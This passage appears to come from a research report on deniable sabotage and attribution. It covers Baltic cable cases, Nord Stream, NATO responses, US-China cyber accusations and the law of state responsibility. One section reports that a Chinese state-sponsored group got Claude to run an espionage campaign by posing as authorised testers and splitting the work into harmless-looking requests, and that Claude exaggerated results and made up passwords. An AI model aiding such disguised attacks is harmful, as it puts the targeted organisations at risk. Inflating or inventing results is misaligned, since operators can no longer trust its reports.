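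Prosecutors could not show that the crew meant to cut cables, so they alleged negligence, but Article 97 covers negligence at sea. Legal scholars had suggested that the article might not protect a crew that dragged an anchor deliberately, though a prosecutor would first need evidence of intent.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal ruled in August 2026 that Finland could prosecute. According to a summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court reasoned that the crime took place partly in Finland because the damage had its effects there. Finland and the Cook Islands could therefore both prosecute unless Article 97 applied. The court accepted that an anchor falling unexpectedly could be an incident of navigation, but held that the episode stopped being one when the crew gave false answers and sailed on for three hours without checking.

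Under the ruling, once officials have radioed a crew about a broken cable, the crew can no longer easily claim that it did not notice, and further damage becomes much easier to prosecute. But the court also had to set aside a 1956 commentary that named cable damage as an example of an incident of navigation, so a higher court could disagree. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) identifies whether cable damage is such an incident as the central legal question. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the three officers have left Finland. The cable's owners want about €105 million from them.

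### Why the Fitburg case succeeded

The Fitburg left St Petersburg on 30 December 2025 with a cargo of Russian steel for Israel. The next day a helicopter crew saw it dragging its anchor. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months.

This time there was evidence against an accident. The anchor was up when the ship left port, and its locking mechanism worked. Someone lowered it before the ship left Russian waters, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*. Investigators found drag marks leading towards the Russian maritime boundary. The anchor gear then crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline over about 130 kilometres. The boatswain helped keep the ship moving for two hours after Finnish officials first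 contacted the crew.

The court concluded that both men knew the anchor was dragging and deliberately endangered vital infrastructure. It held that Finland had jurisdiction because the men had acted intentionally and the consequences were in Finland, even though the damage was in Estonia's economic zone, according to RMF24's *Przez 130 km ciągnęli kotwicę po dnie Bałtyku. Uszkodzone kable i wyrok*. The captain intends to appeal.

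The court found the captain and the boatswain guilty, but it did not establish that Moscow was responsible. The prosecutors did not claim that the captain ordered anyone to lower the anchor or that the boatswain helped to lower it. A crew that knows its anchor is dragging may not intend to cut a cable, and even if it does, a government may not have asked it to.

### The case for accidents

By January 2025 the United States and half a dozen European security services had found no sign that the suspected ships had dragged their anchors intentionally or on Moscow's orders, according to The Spokesman-Review. They blamed inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships, based on intercepted communications and other secret intelligence. American officials said there were "clear explanations" in each case. Later that year, officials from several countries on the North and Baltic Seas gave a similar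 account in The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*.

In Hindustan Times' *A rash of Baltic cable-cutting raises fears of sabotage*, Andres Vosman, a former deputy head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, listed ordinary reasons for the rise in incidents: more ships sail to Russia, many are in poor condition, there are more cables to hit, and people pay more attention. Estonia's justice ministry thought storms had probably caused some of the faults around New Year 2026.

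Tim Stevens, a security scholar at King's College London, told The Record that the public evidence did not support the conclusion that the incidents were accidents. Outsiders cannot check the intercepts, and the lack of an order in them is weaker evidence if Russia gives its orders through intermediaries. The intelligence services also reached their conclusion before the Fitburg sailed, and poor maintenance is hard to blame in that case because the ship's anchor lock worked. Each ship is best judged separately. The Vezhen was probably an accident and the Fitburg's crew probably acted deliberately, while the Yi Peng 3 remains unclear because China limited the investigation.

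### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022 explosions destroyed three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic from Russia to Germany. Ukraine blamed Russia, and many Western politicians and commentators suspected it. Russia had a motive, because it had spent months using gas supplies to put pressure on Europe, and it had the submarines and divers to carry out the attack. Moscow blamed Britain and later the United States. All the accused governments denied responsibility.

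German investigators instead examined a rented yacht, the *Andromeda*, and found traces of explosives on board. They now accuse a group of Ukrainians. Italy extradited one suspect to Germany in November 2025, while a Polish court refused to extradite another and released him. Kyiv denies ordering the attack, and the suspects have not been convicted.

People suspected Russia of the explosions because it had a motive, the means and a record of hostile acts, and they now suspect it of cutting cables for the same reasons. Those reasons are enough to start an investigation, but after the explosions they led people to suspect what now looks like the wrong country. Denials did not help identify the right one, because innocent and guilty governments alike denied involvement.

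Nord Stream also shows that a victim may prefer not to press an ally. Germany treated the attack as a crime by individuals and kept sending Ukraine weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the problem with Nord Stream was that it had been built. Kyiv's denial let Berlin pursue the suspects in court without having to decide how to respond to Ukraine.

### An alliance that has to agree

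Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each then decides how to help. NATO has said since 2016 that a hybrid attack, which mixes methods such as sabotage and hacking, could be serious enough to qualify. But all the members have to agree that a particular attack does.

Doubt matters more in a group of 32 governments than in one cabinet. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence has a 95 per cent chance of convincing each government. If they decided independently, the chance of convincing all 32 would be 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because governments influence each other and a reluctant ally often gives way. Still, Russia only has to leave one or two governments with an excuse, even if it can't persuade most of Europe that it is innocent.

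Van Bladel (2025) observes in *The Fire, the Ice, and the Fog* that Europe's debate about the Russian threat is sharply divided along ideological and geographical lines. Better evidence would not necessarily end the division, because a government can accept that Russia started a fire and still think a joint response is too dangerous.

The consensus rule does not stop members from acting alone. Britain expelled Russia's defence attaché in May 2024, weeks after charging the first Leyton suspects. Poland closed Russian consulates one by one in response to sabotage, the last after explosives damaged a railway line in November 2025. Finland boarded ships, and the European Union imposed sanctions on people and units it linked to the attacks.

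NATO mostly tried to make sabotage harder. In January 2025 it launched Baltic Sentry, which added frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones to the Baltic. Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026) lists no new suspected ship between the Vezhen in January and the Fitburg in December. The patrols may have deterred saboteurs, but they may equally have prompted careless captains to check their anchors.

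Allies have also told Moscow what they know. In the spring of 2026 British, Norwegian and American forces interrupted a Russian exercise near Svalbard, in the Arctic, where deep-sea vessels were practising a way to disable cables without revealing who had done it. Britain and Norway then told Russia they had discovered the technology, according to The Insider's *NATO allies disrupt Russian preparations to disable Arctic undersea cables near Svalbard*, which retells a Reuters report. Such a warning removes some of the protection that secrecy gives an attacker, and the allies can deliver it before any damage is done.

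### Pressure without a demand

Most theory in this field explains how an attacker avoids retaliation, but Troitskiy (2026) argues in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* that Russia also wants something from its victims. The paper uses "tacit coercion" for deniable attacks meant to signal quietly that an adversary should change its behaviour. Whereas ordinary deterrence depends on clear red lines and explicit threats, tacit coercion depends on the target guessing who is responsible and worrying about what might come next. Because nobody has made a public demand, the target can give in without anyone noticing.

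He thinks this puts Western leaders in a dilemma. They may play down an incident in public while recognising the pattern in private. That keeps the peace for now, but if they do it too often, such attacks become normal and Russia grows bolder.

Russia hardly needs to state a demand, because everyone knows it wants Europe to stop arming Ukraine. Troitskiy treats the cable cuts as examples of tacit coercion, but they fit his argument poorly. In 2024 and 2025, ministers such as Pistorius spoke of sabotage in public while intelligence services privately concluded that the ships had made mistakes, which is the reverse of the pattern he describes. The parcel fires fit his argument better, since Western officials said little in public for months while they privately warned Moscow.

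*Europe's Strategic Trap* (2026), by the Dutch research institute HCSS, goes further, arguing that Russia chooses its targets rationally and that the campaign is succeeding in reducing European support for Ukraine. It proposes that every attack should bring Ukraine more help, so that sabotage defeats its purpose. The claim of success is hard to reconcile with the rise in European military aid in 2025, as American aid dried up. Some governments might have given more without the sabotage, but it is difficult to separate its effect from those of tight budgets and tired voters. The survey experiment about an explosion in Poland also gives some reason to doubt that unclaimed attacks are good at winning concessions.

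### Doubt, fear or modest damage

Doubt about Russia's responsibility is a good explanation for Europe's restraint over the cables. No government could reasonably have punished Russia for the Vezhen incident, and even the Fitburg convictions do not show who wanted the anchor lowered.

Uncertainty about who was responsible does not explain the limited response to the fires. Britain, Poland and Lithuania were confident enough to accuse Russia publicly, but they limited themselves to prosecutions, expulsions and closing consulates. The damage was small enough to make this restraint easy. The Leyton fire cost about £1 million, and telecom companies can usually reroute traffic and repair a damaged cable within a couple of weeks.

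An older case better shows whether European restraint comes from doubt about who is responsible or from fear of war. In 2014, explosions at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, in the Czech Republic, killed two people. In 2021 the Czech government publicly blamed the GRU, and Russia denied it. Prague expelled 18 Russian diplomats and later cut the size of the Russian embassy. Although people had died and the government had little doubt about who was responsible, nobody seriously proposed a military response. The delay of more than six years must have been part of the reason, but fear of war with a nuclear power is the simplest explanation for why Europeans keep to expulsions even when they are sure.

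In its warning over the parcels, the White House tied its threat to deaths, which suggests that the amount of damage still matters. In the earlier formula, the loss of a full passenger plane could raise D, the value of deterring another attack, enough to outweigh even a very high C, the expected loss from a war.

Russia's denials probably have more effect below that level. If Putin had announced that Russia burned the Leyton warehouse, Britain would have found it very hard to treat the fire as a police matter, and NATO would have had to discuss it as an attack on a member. Because Russia denied it, Britain could imprison five men, expel an attaché and leave NATO out of it.

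## Public attribution and blanket denial in cyber operations between the United States and China

Like Britain after the Leyton fire, the United States has left much Chinese hacking to its prosecutors, but it also imposes sanctions and often accuses China openly. China denies the accusations. An American accusation does not amount to acknowledgment, but it ends the victim's silence. Truman's officials could pretend not to notice Soviet pilots over Korea, but a government that has publicly named the Chinese unit reading its companies' email must justify a mild response some other way.

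### How investigators identify a sponsor

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) separates three findings that people call attribution: which machine an attack came from, who was using it, and who was ultimately responsible.

Investigators usually begin by recovering the malicious code, listing the servers the intruders used and comparing both with earlier break-ins. Language settings, working hours and reused email accounts may then lead them to particular people. Connecting those people to a government is the hardest step, and it usually takes more than computer forensics. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, includes intercepted communications, human sources, history and geopolitics among the evidence, and notes that ultimate responsibility is partly a legal and political question.

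Hackers can plant misleading clues. American officials concluded that the Russian spies who hacked the 2018 Winter Olympics had tried to make the attack look like the work of North Korea.

Even when hackers are correctly identified, their government's role can remain unclear. The security scholar Jason Healey lists ten degrees of state responsibility, from a state that tries to stop the hackers on its territory to one that attacks alongside them. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese volume, suggests that the more closely a government watches its population, the more likely it is that the government at least tolerates hackers working there. That reasoning counts against China, but it is better evidence that Beijing tolerated an attack than that it ordered one.

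*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, from the technical details of a break-in to who wanted it and why. Intelligence agencies express the remaining doubt as low, moderate or high confidence. A high-confidence judgment is based on good sources that agree, but it can still be wrong.

### What governments publish and what they keep back

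An attribution can become public through a security company's report, an indictment, a sanctions notice, a joint statement with allies or an anonymous briefing. American law requires the government to name the people it prosecutes or sanctions, so some accusations are by-products of a decision to prosecute or impose sanctions.

Governments often have good reason not to name the state behind a cyber operation. Hackers who learn that someone is watching them change their methods, and the watchers can no longer see what they are doing. The accused state may retaliate, and voters may demand a stronger response than the government wants to give. Once a state is named, insurers may also call the attack an act of war and refuse to pay the victims.

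Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that few official attributions of cyber operations give evidence or state a confidence level. The Netherlands did publish detailed evidence in 2018. That April, Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU in a car full of hacking equipment outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In October the government published their passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from the GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. This gave away few secrets because, unusually, the Russians already knew how they had been caught. Russia still rejected the allegations.

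A Chinese contributor to the volume by Levite and colleagues compares public attribution to a trial without cross-examination or an agreed standard of proof. The contributor concedes in the same chapter that a government whose intelligence service stands accused would probably not confess however good the evidence was. More disclosure would therefore mainly help persuade third countries. Jon Bateman, an American contributor, found no public attribution by the US government that had later proved wrong. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because outsiders rarely see enough evidence to catch a mistake.

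### Mandiant and the five officers

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from 141 organisations. Mandiant had watched the intruders log in to their attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97 per cent of those sessions they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. The unit's headquarters was in the same part of the city. China's defence ministry replied that hackers routinely hijack other people's internet addresses, and that most of the attacks on its own websites came from the United States.

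Because a company had made the accusation, the US government could avoid endorsing it, and did not endorse it until May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and a trade union. None of the five has stood trial. China called the charges fabricated and withdrew from a bilateral working group on cyber issues.

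The indictment covered commercial theft but not ordinary espionage. American officials wanted to establish that a state may spy on another government but may not steal trade secrets to help its own companies. They kept to this distinction in 2015, after hackers took the personnel records of millions of federal employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

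### The 2015 commitment

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States had been threatening sanctions. China could accept the commitment without admitting to past theft, so its denials may have made the deal easier to reach.

Chinese commercial hacking then fell, according to American officials and private security companies. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that it had dropped "dramatically" after the agreement but had since gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

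The decline in Chinese hacking is the best evidence that naming can change a state's behaviour, but its cause is uncertain. The security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported in 2016 that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing fits the indictment as a cause, but it also fits Xi's campaign against corruption in the army and his reorganisation of its hacking units, which would have reduced private theft by officers whatever Washington did. Some of the work also moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors, who were harder to detect. Levite and colleagues report that American analysts also disagree about why the hacking later resumed. Some think China was never deterred, and others blame the general worsening of relations.

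### Microsoft Exchange

In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group on 2 March. On 19 July the US government attributed the attack to hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security and announced that the European Union, NATO, Britain, Japan and others had joined it.

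The allies' statements differed. Britain blamed Chinese state-backed actors, while the EU said that the activity had come from Chinese territory. NATO "acknowledged" the statements of members that had blamed China, wording that all its members could accept.

The same day, Washington unsealed charges against four Chinese nationals over earlier hacking, but it imposed no sanctions for the Exchange hack. In April it had sanctioned Russian companies and expelled Russian diplomats, partly over the SolarWinds hack, a much more selective espionage operation. An official briefing reporters on the Exchange statement said "no one action can change China's behavior in cyberspace". China's foreign ministry called the accusation a fabrication and cited a Chinese security company's claim that the CIA had been hacking Chinese targets for 11 years.

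### Access placed in advance

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese group it called Volt Typhoon was inside infrastructure networks in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 American agencies had high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves to sabotage infrastructure. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

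This access matters because preparation is the slow part of a cyberattack. An intruder has to get in, steal an administrator's password, find the computers that control the pumps or switches, and learn which command would break something. Stuxnet worked only because its makers knew which motors they were attacking. A state that had already done this work could act within minutes, while a state that began on the first day of a war would probably finish too late.

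Until an intruder uses its access for sabotage, the access harms nobody, so the victim has little to retaliate for. The intrusion may also look like espionage, since an intruder needs much the same access to spy on a network as to sabotage it. American officials inferred preparation for sabotage mainly from the choice of targets, such as small water utilities, which have few secrets worth stealing.

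Hidden access to a network is hard to use as a threat because a government that finds out about it will start removing it. When American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, they helped utilities search for the intruders, but they also publicized a Chinese capability without Beijing having to claim it.

Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign American officials disclosed in late 2024, looks much more like traditional espionage. Its hackers broke into American telecommunications companies and obtained officials' calls and text messages, as SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China* reports. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it linked to the group. In August agencies from 13 countries named that company and two others in a joint technical advisory. But late that year, according to the Financial Times, Washington shelved plans to sanction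 the Ministry of State Security over the campaign to protect a trade truce with Beijing.

### China's counter-accusations

Chinese officials typically respond to hacking accusations by saying that China opposes hacking, that the accuser has shown no proof, and that the United States is the worst offender. ORF America, a Washington think tank, quotes a Chinese statement calling the United States "the world's largest source of cyber attacks".

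For years, though, Beijing rarely accused Washington of particular operations. In March 2022 the Chinese contributor to Levite and colleagues wrote that China had made no public attribution of its own, apart from joining the criticism after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. That September Chinese agencies accused the NSA in detail of hacking a university in Xi'an. In 2024 China's national computer virus centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had misrepresented it to win bigger budgets. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list for attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time.

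Chinese accusations now take a form close to the American ones, with a technical report, named individuals and a law-enforcement notice. Levite and colleagues had listed the risk that naming foreign hackers would set a precedent for naming American ones. Some of the Chinese accusations may be true, since the United States does hack Chinese targets. The NSA almost never confirms or denies such claims, so the two governments now accuse each other in public without acknowledging their own operations.

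### The Geneva meeting

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in December 2024, weeks before Joe Biden left office. Four months later The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. TheBlaze's *Chinese official avows Beijing is behind cyberattacks on US, identifies motive* names the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the foreign ministry. Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the Americans were startled because they were used to hearing Chinese officials blame criminals.

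Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) argue in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* that a hacker who only wants information gains nothing by claiming a break-in and may lose access. A state that wants to coerce its victim has to show that it could attack again, which it can do publicly or privately. A public claim also impresses bystanders, but a private one lets the victim give in without its own public knowing.

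The Geneva remarks fit the private version. They added the political demand that the intrusions had lacked, while letting China keep denying everything in public. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from unnamed American officials interpreting an ambiguous statement. The leak then removed much of the privacy, and The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* reported that senior members of the Trump administration promised more aggressive cyber operations against China. Outsiders also could not tell whether such a warning had worked, because, as Poznansky and Perkoski point out, a victim who gives in to a secret threat has every reason to pretend that it changed its mind freely.

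Private channels can also reduce tension. Levite and colleagues include a chapter on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, passed complaints through attachés and met every year. This reduced the pressure on both governments to respond to collisions in public. A similar arrangement would be harder to set up for hacking because hackers, unlike ship captains, don't want the other side to see them.

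### A company accuses a state

On 13 November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to run an espionage campaign. The hackers posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and broke their work into small requests that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords it had made up.

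Anthropic said it had high confidence in the Chinese link but did not publish its evidence, and some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details they needed to check it. In 2013, Mandiant had studied traces that hackers left on victims' networks, which other firms could also look for. Anthropic had the accounts the hackers used and their instructions to the model, which may be better evidence but could be seen only by Anthropic. China gave its standard reply that it opposes hacking and that accusations need evidence.

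Other governments have made more cautious accusations in 2026. In February Singapore disclosed that the group UNC3886 had attacked all four of its main telecommunications operators. Security companies link the group to China, but Singapore's government named only the group. A small state that trades heavily with China can warn its companies this way without forcing Beijing to respond. Also in February, Norway's security service said that Salt Typhoon had compromised Norwegian organisations, and in March the European Union sanctioned two Chinese companies over hacking.

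### How to name an attacker and not retaliate

American governments have repeatedly and publicly accused China of cyber operations without visibly attacking it in return. If silence relieves the pressure to retaliate, as one theory holds, these accusations should have made restraint harder. Several features of the accusations help explain why they have not led to a visible attack.

An indictment is itself a response to an attack. After the Iranian attacks on American banks' websites, the banks demanded that Washington respond, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians. The charges let the government answer the accusation that it was doing nothing. In the earlier formula, this lowered A, the harm of visibly backing down.

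Officials also choose what to call the attack. Clapper spoke of the theft of the personnel records as something all large states do to each other. In June 2025 Donald Trump responded similarly to a question about Chinese hacking, saying that the United States did it to China too. If an attack counts as spying, hardly anyone expects a military response. American statements usually call an operation irresponsible or reckless rather than illegal, partly because the United States may want to conduct similar operations.

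Governments can also choose when to accuse another state. According to Levite and colleagues, Western officials who acknowledge a breach more often than not blame a state without at first naming it. That gives them time to complain privately or choose a response. The Dutch used their six-month delay to recruit allies. But a company report or a leak can take this choice away. Egloff and Smeets also warn that once a government has complained privately, the accused may see a public accusation as an escalation.

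Abramson and Baram (2024), in *Saving face in the cyberspace*, studied how Gulf governments spoke about hacks that had become embarrassingly public. Officials played down the damage, praised their own response and accused others. The study shows how a government can use public statements to save face after an attack is exposed, but it does not test whether those statements reduce demands for retaliation. It also covers authoritarian states, where the opposition can't easily call the government weak.

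The public record probably understates U.S. retaliation, because a cyberattack on the accused state, unlike a sanction, need not be announced. Most of the Chinese operations stole information, and war with China would be extremely damaging, so the United States would almost certainly have avoided using force over them even if Beijing had claimed every one. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how much China's denials matter.

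### Does naming without punishment make things worse?

Most American experts doubt that shame alone will stop a state from hacking. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups that researchers had exposed. Exposure did not deter the groups, but several went quiet for a while, presumably to replace their tools. Such disruption is temporary, and hackers have become used to it.

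Critics argue that repeated accusations without serious consequences damage deterrence, because the attacker and other states learn from each one that Washington knows what happened and is willing to do little about it. Some analysts think the publicity about Russian interference in American politics encouraged Iran to expand its own influence operations. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams made the case against the indictments in 2018, when Chinese commercial hacking had picked up again after the 2015 agreement.

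The campaigns did continue, as the critics say, but naming should be compared with staying silent, which does not punish the attacker either. If the victim says nothing, the attacker may think that it has escaped notice or that the victim does not mind. Egloff and Smeets observe that other states may read long toleration as consent. Naming also gives defenders a reason to act. Anne Neuberger, then at the NSA, said that network operators patch a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it.

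Bateman adds that the United States has not suffered a catastrophic cyberattack. This might mean that deterrence works against the most severe attacks, or equally that nobody has yet wanted to carry one out. Volt Typhoon makes the second possibility more worrying, because the United States says China was preparing for a war that has not started.

A government probably damages deterrence most when it promises consequences and then drops them for unrelated reasons. The shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon are the closest example. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the penalty for hacking American telephone companies depended less on what its hackers did than on how the trade talks were going.

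## What non-acknowledgment does in law

China can deny an American hacking charge and never have to argue that the hacking was lawful. An attack can break international law whether or not the attacker admits it, but an admission gives the victim proof and puts the attacker under pressure to justify the attack legally. Non-acknowledgment avoids both, though it also has legal disadvantages, including some for the attacker's own agents.

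### What an admission commits a state to

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. A government that admits to blowing up a factory abroad can therefore justify it only by claiming that the other government consented, that the Security Council authorised the attack, or that it acted in self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including the American and British ones, think a state may also strike first against an imminent attack. Peacetime sabotage rarely fits any of these justifications. A state that wrecks a rival's machines because of what the rival might build in a few years is acting earlier than most versions of the doctrine of anticipatory self-defence allow.

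Article 51 also obliges a state to report its defensive measures to the Security Council immediately, which it cannot do while refusing to admit them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had justified its support for the Contras as defending El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua, but it had never reported this to the Council. The judges treated the missing report as a sign that the United States had not itself believed it was acting in self-defence. They pointed out that American diplomats had made the same argument against the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, arguing that a state does not lose the right to defend itself by failing to report.

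In 1981 the Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's claim that it had bombed the Osirak reactor in self-defence. Because no state claimed responsibility for the later strike on al-Kibar at the time, the Council had no self-defence claim to consider.

Smaller acts of sabotage may not count as force at all, though they can still violate the victim's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so an attacker may use force illegally without giving the victim a right to use force in return. The Tallinn Manual (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

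### Whose act it was

Governments and courts take most of the rules on state responsibility from *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state is responsible for everything its organs, including its army and intelligence services, do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

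The ICJ set a high standard for control in 1986. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras and helped choose their targets. That did not make the Contras' abuses of civilians American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. But the court held the United States responsible for what its own agents had done, such as mining Nicaraguan harbours, and for arming and training the Contras. Using a proxy therefore spared Washington part of the responsibility. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ declined to use it for state responsibility in 2007.

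The rule on instructions matters more for the recruits Russia is accused of hiring online. If a Russian military intelligence officer pays a stranger to post a particular parcel and it catches fire, the fire is Russia's act, however little the stranger knows. The difficulty is proving that the person behind the online alias was an officer. Under the Nicaragua test, funding a group in general is not enough. Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed Wagner, but that alone would not make a Wagner-sponsored arson a Russian act.

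A state can also become responsible for something it did not do by adopting it afterward. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ found in 1980 that the seizure was not initially Iran's act, but that the continued occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini approved and decided to prolong it. The Commission turned this into Article 11, under which a state answers for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. According to the Commission's commentary, praising an attack or merely confirming that it happened is not enough.

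Claiming another party's attack can therefore make a state liable for the damage. If Tehran had declared the Houthis' 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities its own operation, it would probably have been liable even if no Iranian had taken part. A state that admits what its own spies did was already responsible, and the admission only proves it.

### Proof without a confession

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines, and Britain could not show who had. In its 1949 judgment the ICJ reasoned that a victim often cannot gather direct proof on territory another state controls. The victim may therefore rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as this leaves "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on the coast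 would have seen anyone laying mines. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and held it liable for failing to warn the ships.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never decided who laid the mines, so no state was judged for laying them. Britain suspected Yugoslavia, which denied it. But the court did rule that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, because the Royal Navy had openly swept the channel without Albania's permission three weeks after the explosions. Britain had argued that it needed the mines as evidence.

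The same reasoning underlies the argument that Beijing must at least be tolerating hackers on networks it monitors so closely. The reasoning is limited because the court also said that a state's control of its territory is not enough to infer its knowledge, and because failing to stop an attack is a lesser wrong than ordering one.

An open secret is weak evidence at the International Court of Justice. In the Nicaragua case, the judges warned that many press reports may all derive from a single source, and then prove no more than that source does. They gave much more weight to officials' statements against their own government's interest, which they treated as "a form of admission". By that standard, Benjamin Netanyahu's 2016 remark about dozens of strikes in Syria would have helped Syria prove that Israel had conducted a campaign of strikes, but not that it had carried out any particular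 one.

The ICJ was again strict about proof in a case over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The second attack followed the mining of the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. American divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but Iran denied responsibility. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. The ruling had little practical effect because it came 15 years after the second attack, and the court found that the United States had not breached the part of the treaty on which Iran had based its case.

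### What the victim can lawfully do

Without attribution, a victim loses the stronger legal responses but keeps the weaker ones.

| Response | Must the victim establish which state did it? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid | No | The act must be lawful anyway |
| Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation | Yes | No force, proportionate, normally after a warning |
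| Armed self-defence | Yes | An armed attack, necessity, proportionality, a report to the Security Council |
| A case at the ICJ | Yes, to the judges' satisfaction | Both states must have accepted the court's jurisdiction |
| A criminal trial | No, only the defendant's guilt | Jurisdiction, and usually custody of the suspect |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that a wronged state may take to make the state responsible stop or pay compensation. According to the Commission's commentary, a government takes countermeasures at its own risk, because a countermeasure against the wrong country is a breach of the law. If Germany had answered the 2022 Nord Stream explosions by suspending obligations it owed to Russia, and German prosecutors are now right about the suspects, Germany would have needed another legal ground for the suspension.

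The victim of sabotage does not have to publish its evidence before it responds. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that international law contains no such duty. The victim's government may therefore rely on secret intelligence, and a denial does not legally prevent it from acting. The denial becomes important if the victim has to convince judges, or allies who would need a legal basis for their own countermeasures or military help.

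### The agent whose government stays silent

Foreign courts generally cannot try a state's officials for their official acts, a protection lawyers call functional immunity. Serhiy Kuznetsov, the former Ukrainian officer whom Germany accuses of organising the Nord Stream attack, claimed it to try to avoid extradition from Italy. He denies taking part. In November 2025 an Italian court held that he had not proved his immunity, partly because no Ukrainian authority had recognised the sabotage as a military operation, according to Bulin's *"Nord Stream" sabotage*. Ukraine's human rights commissioner had confirmed only that Kuznetsov was serving in the armed forces at the time.

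An admission from Kyiv might not have protected Kuznetsov from prosecution. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that functional immunity does not cover violent acts carried out under an intelligence service's control. The court also thought he probably could not claim a soldier's legal protection, which does not extend to covert activity, according to Bulin's *German court keeps Ukrainian veteran Serhiy Kuznetsov in custody*. The judges considered it highly probable that the saboteurs had acted for a foreign state, according to Евроком's *Der Spiegel* (2026), a Bulgarian account of the German magazine's reporting.

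A former Ukrainian officer went on trial in Hamburg over the Nord Stream sabotage on 14 October 2026. His lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy rules forbade him to speak and that Germany could not convict a man unable to defend himself. The judges rejected the argument because another country's service rules do not limit a defendant's freedom to testify in Germany, according to Associated Press' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). Volodymyr Zelenskyy still denies Ukraine was involved.

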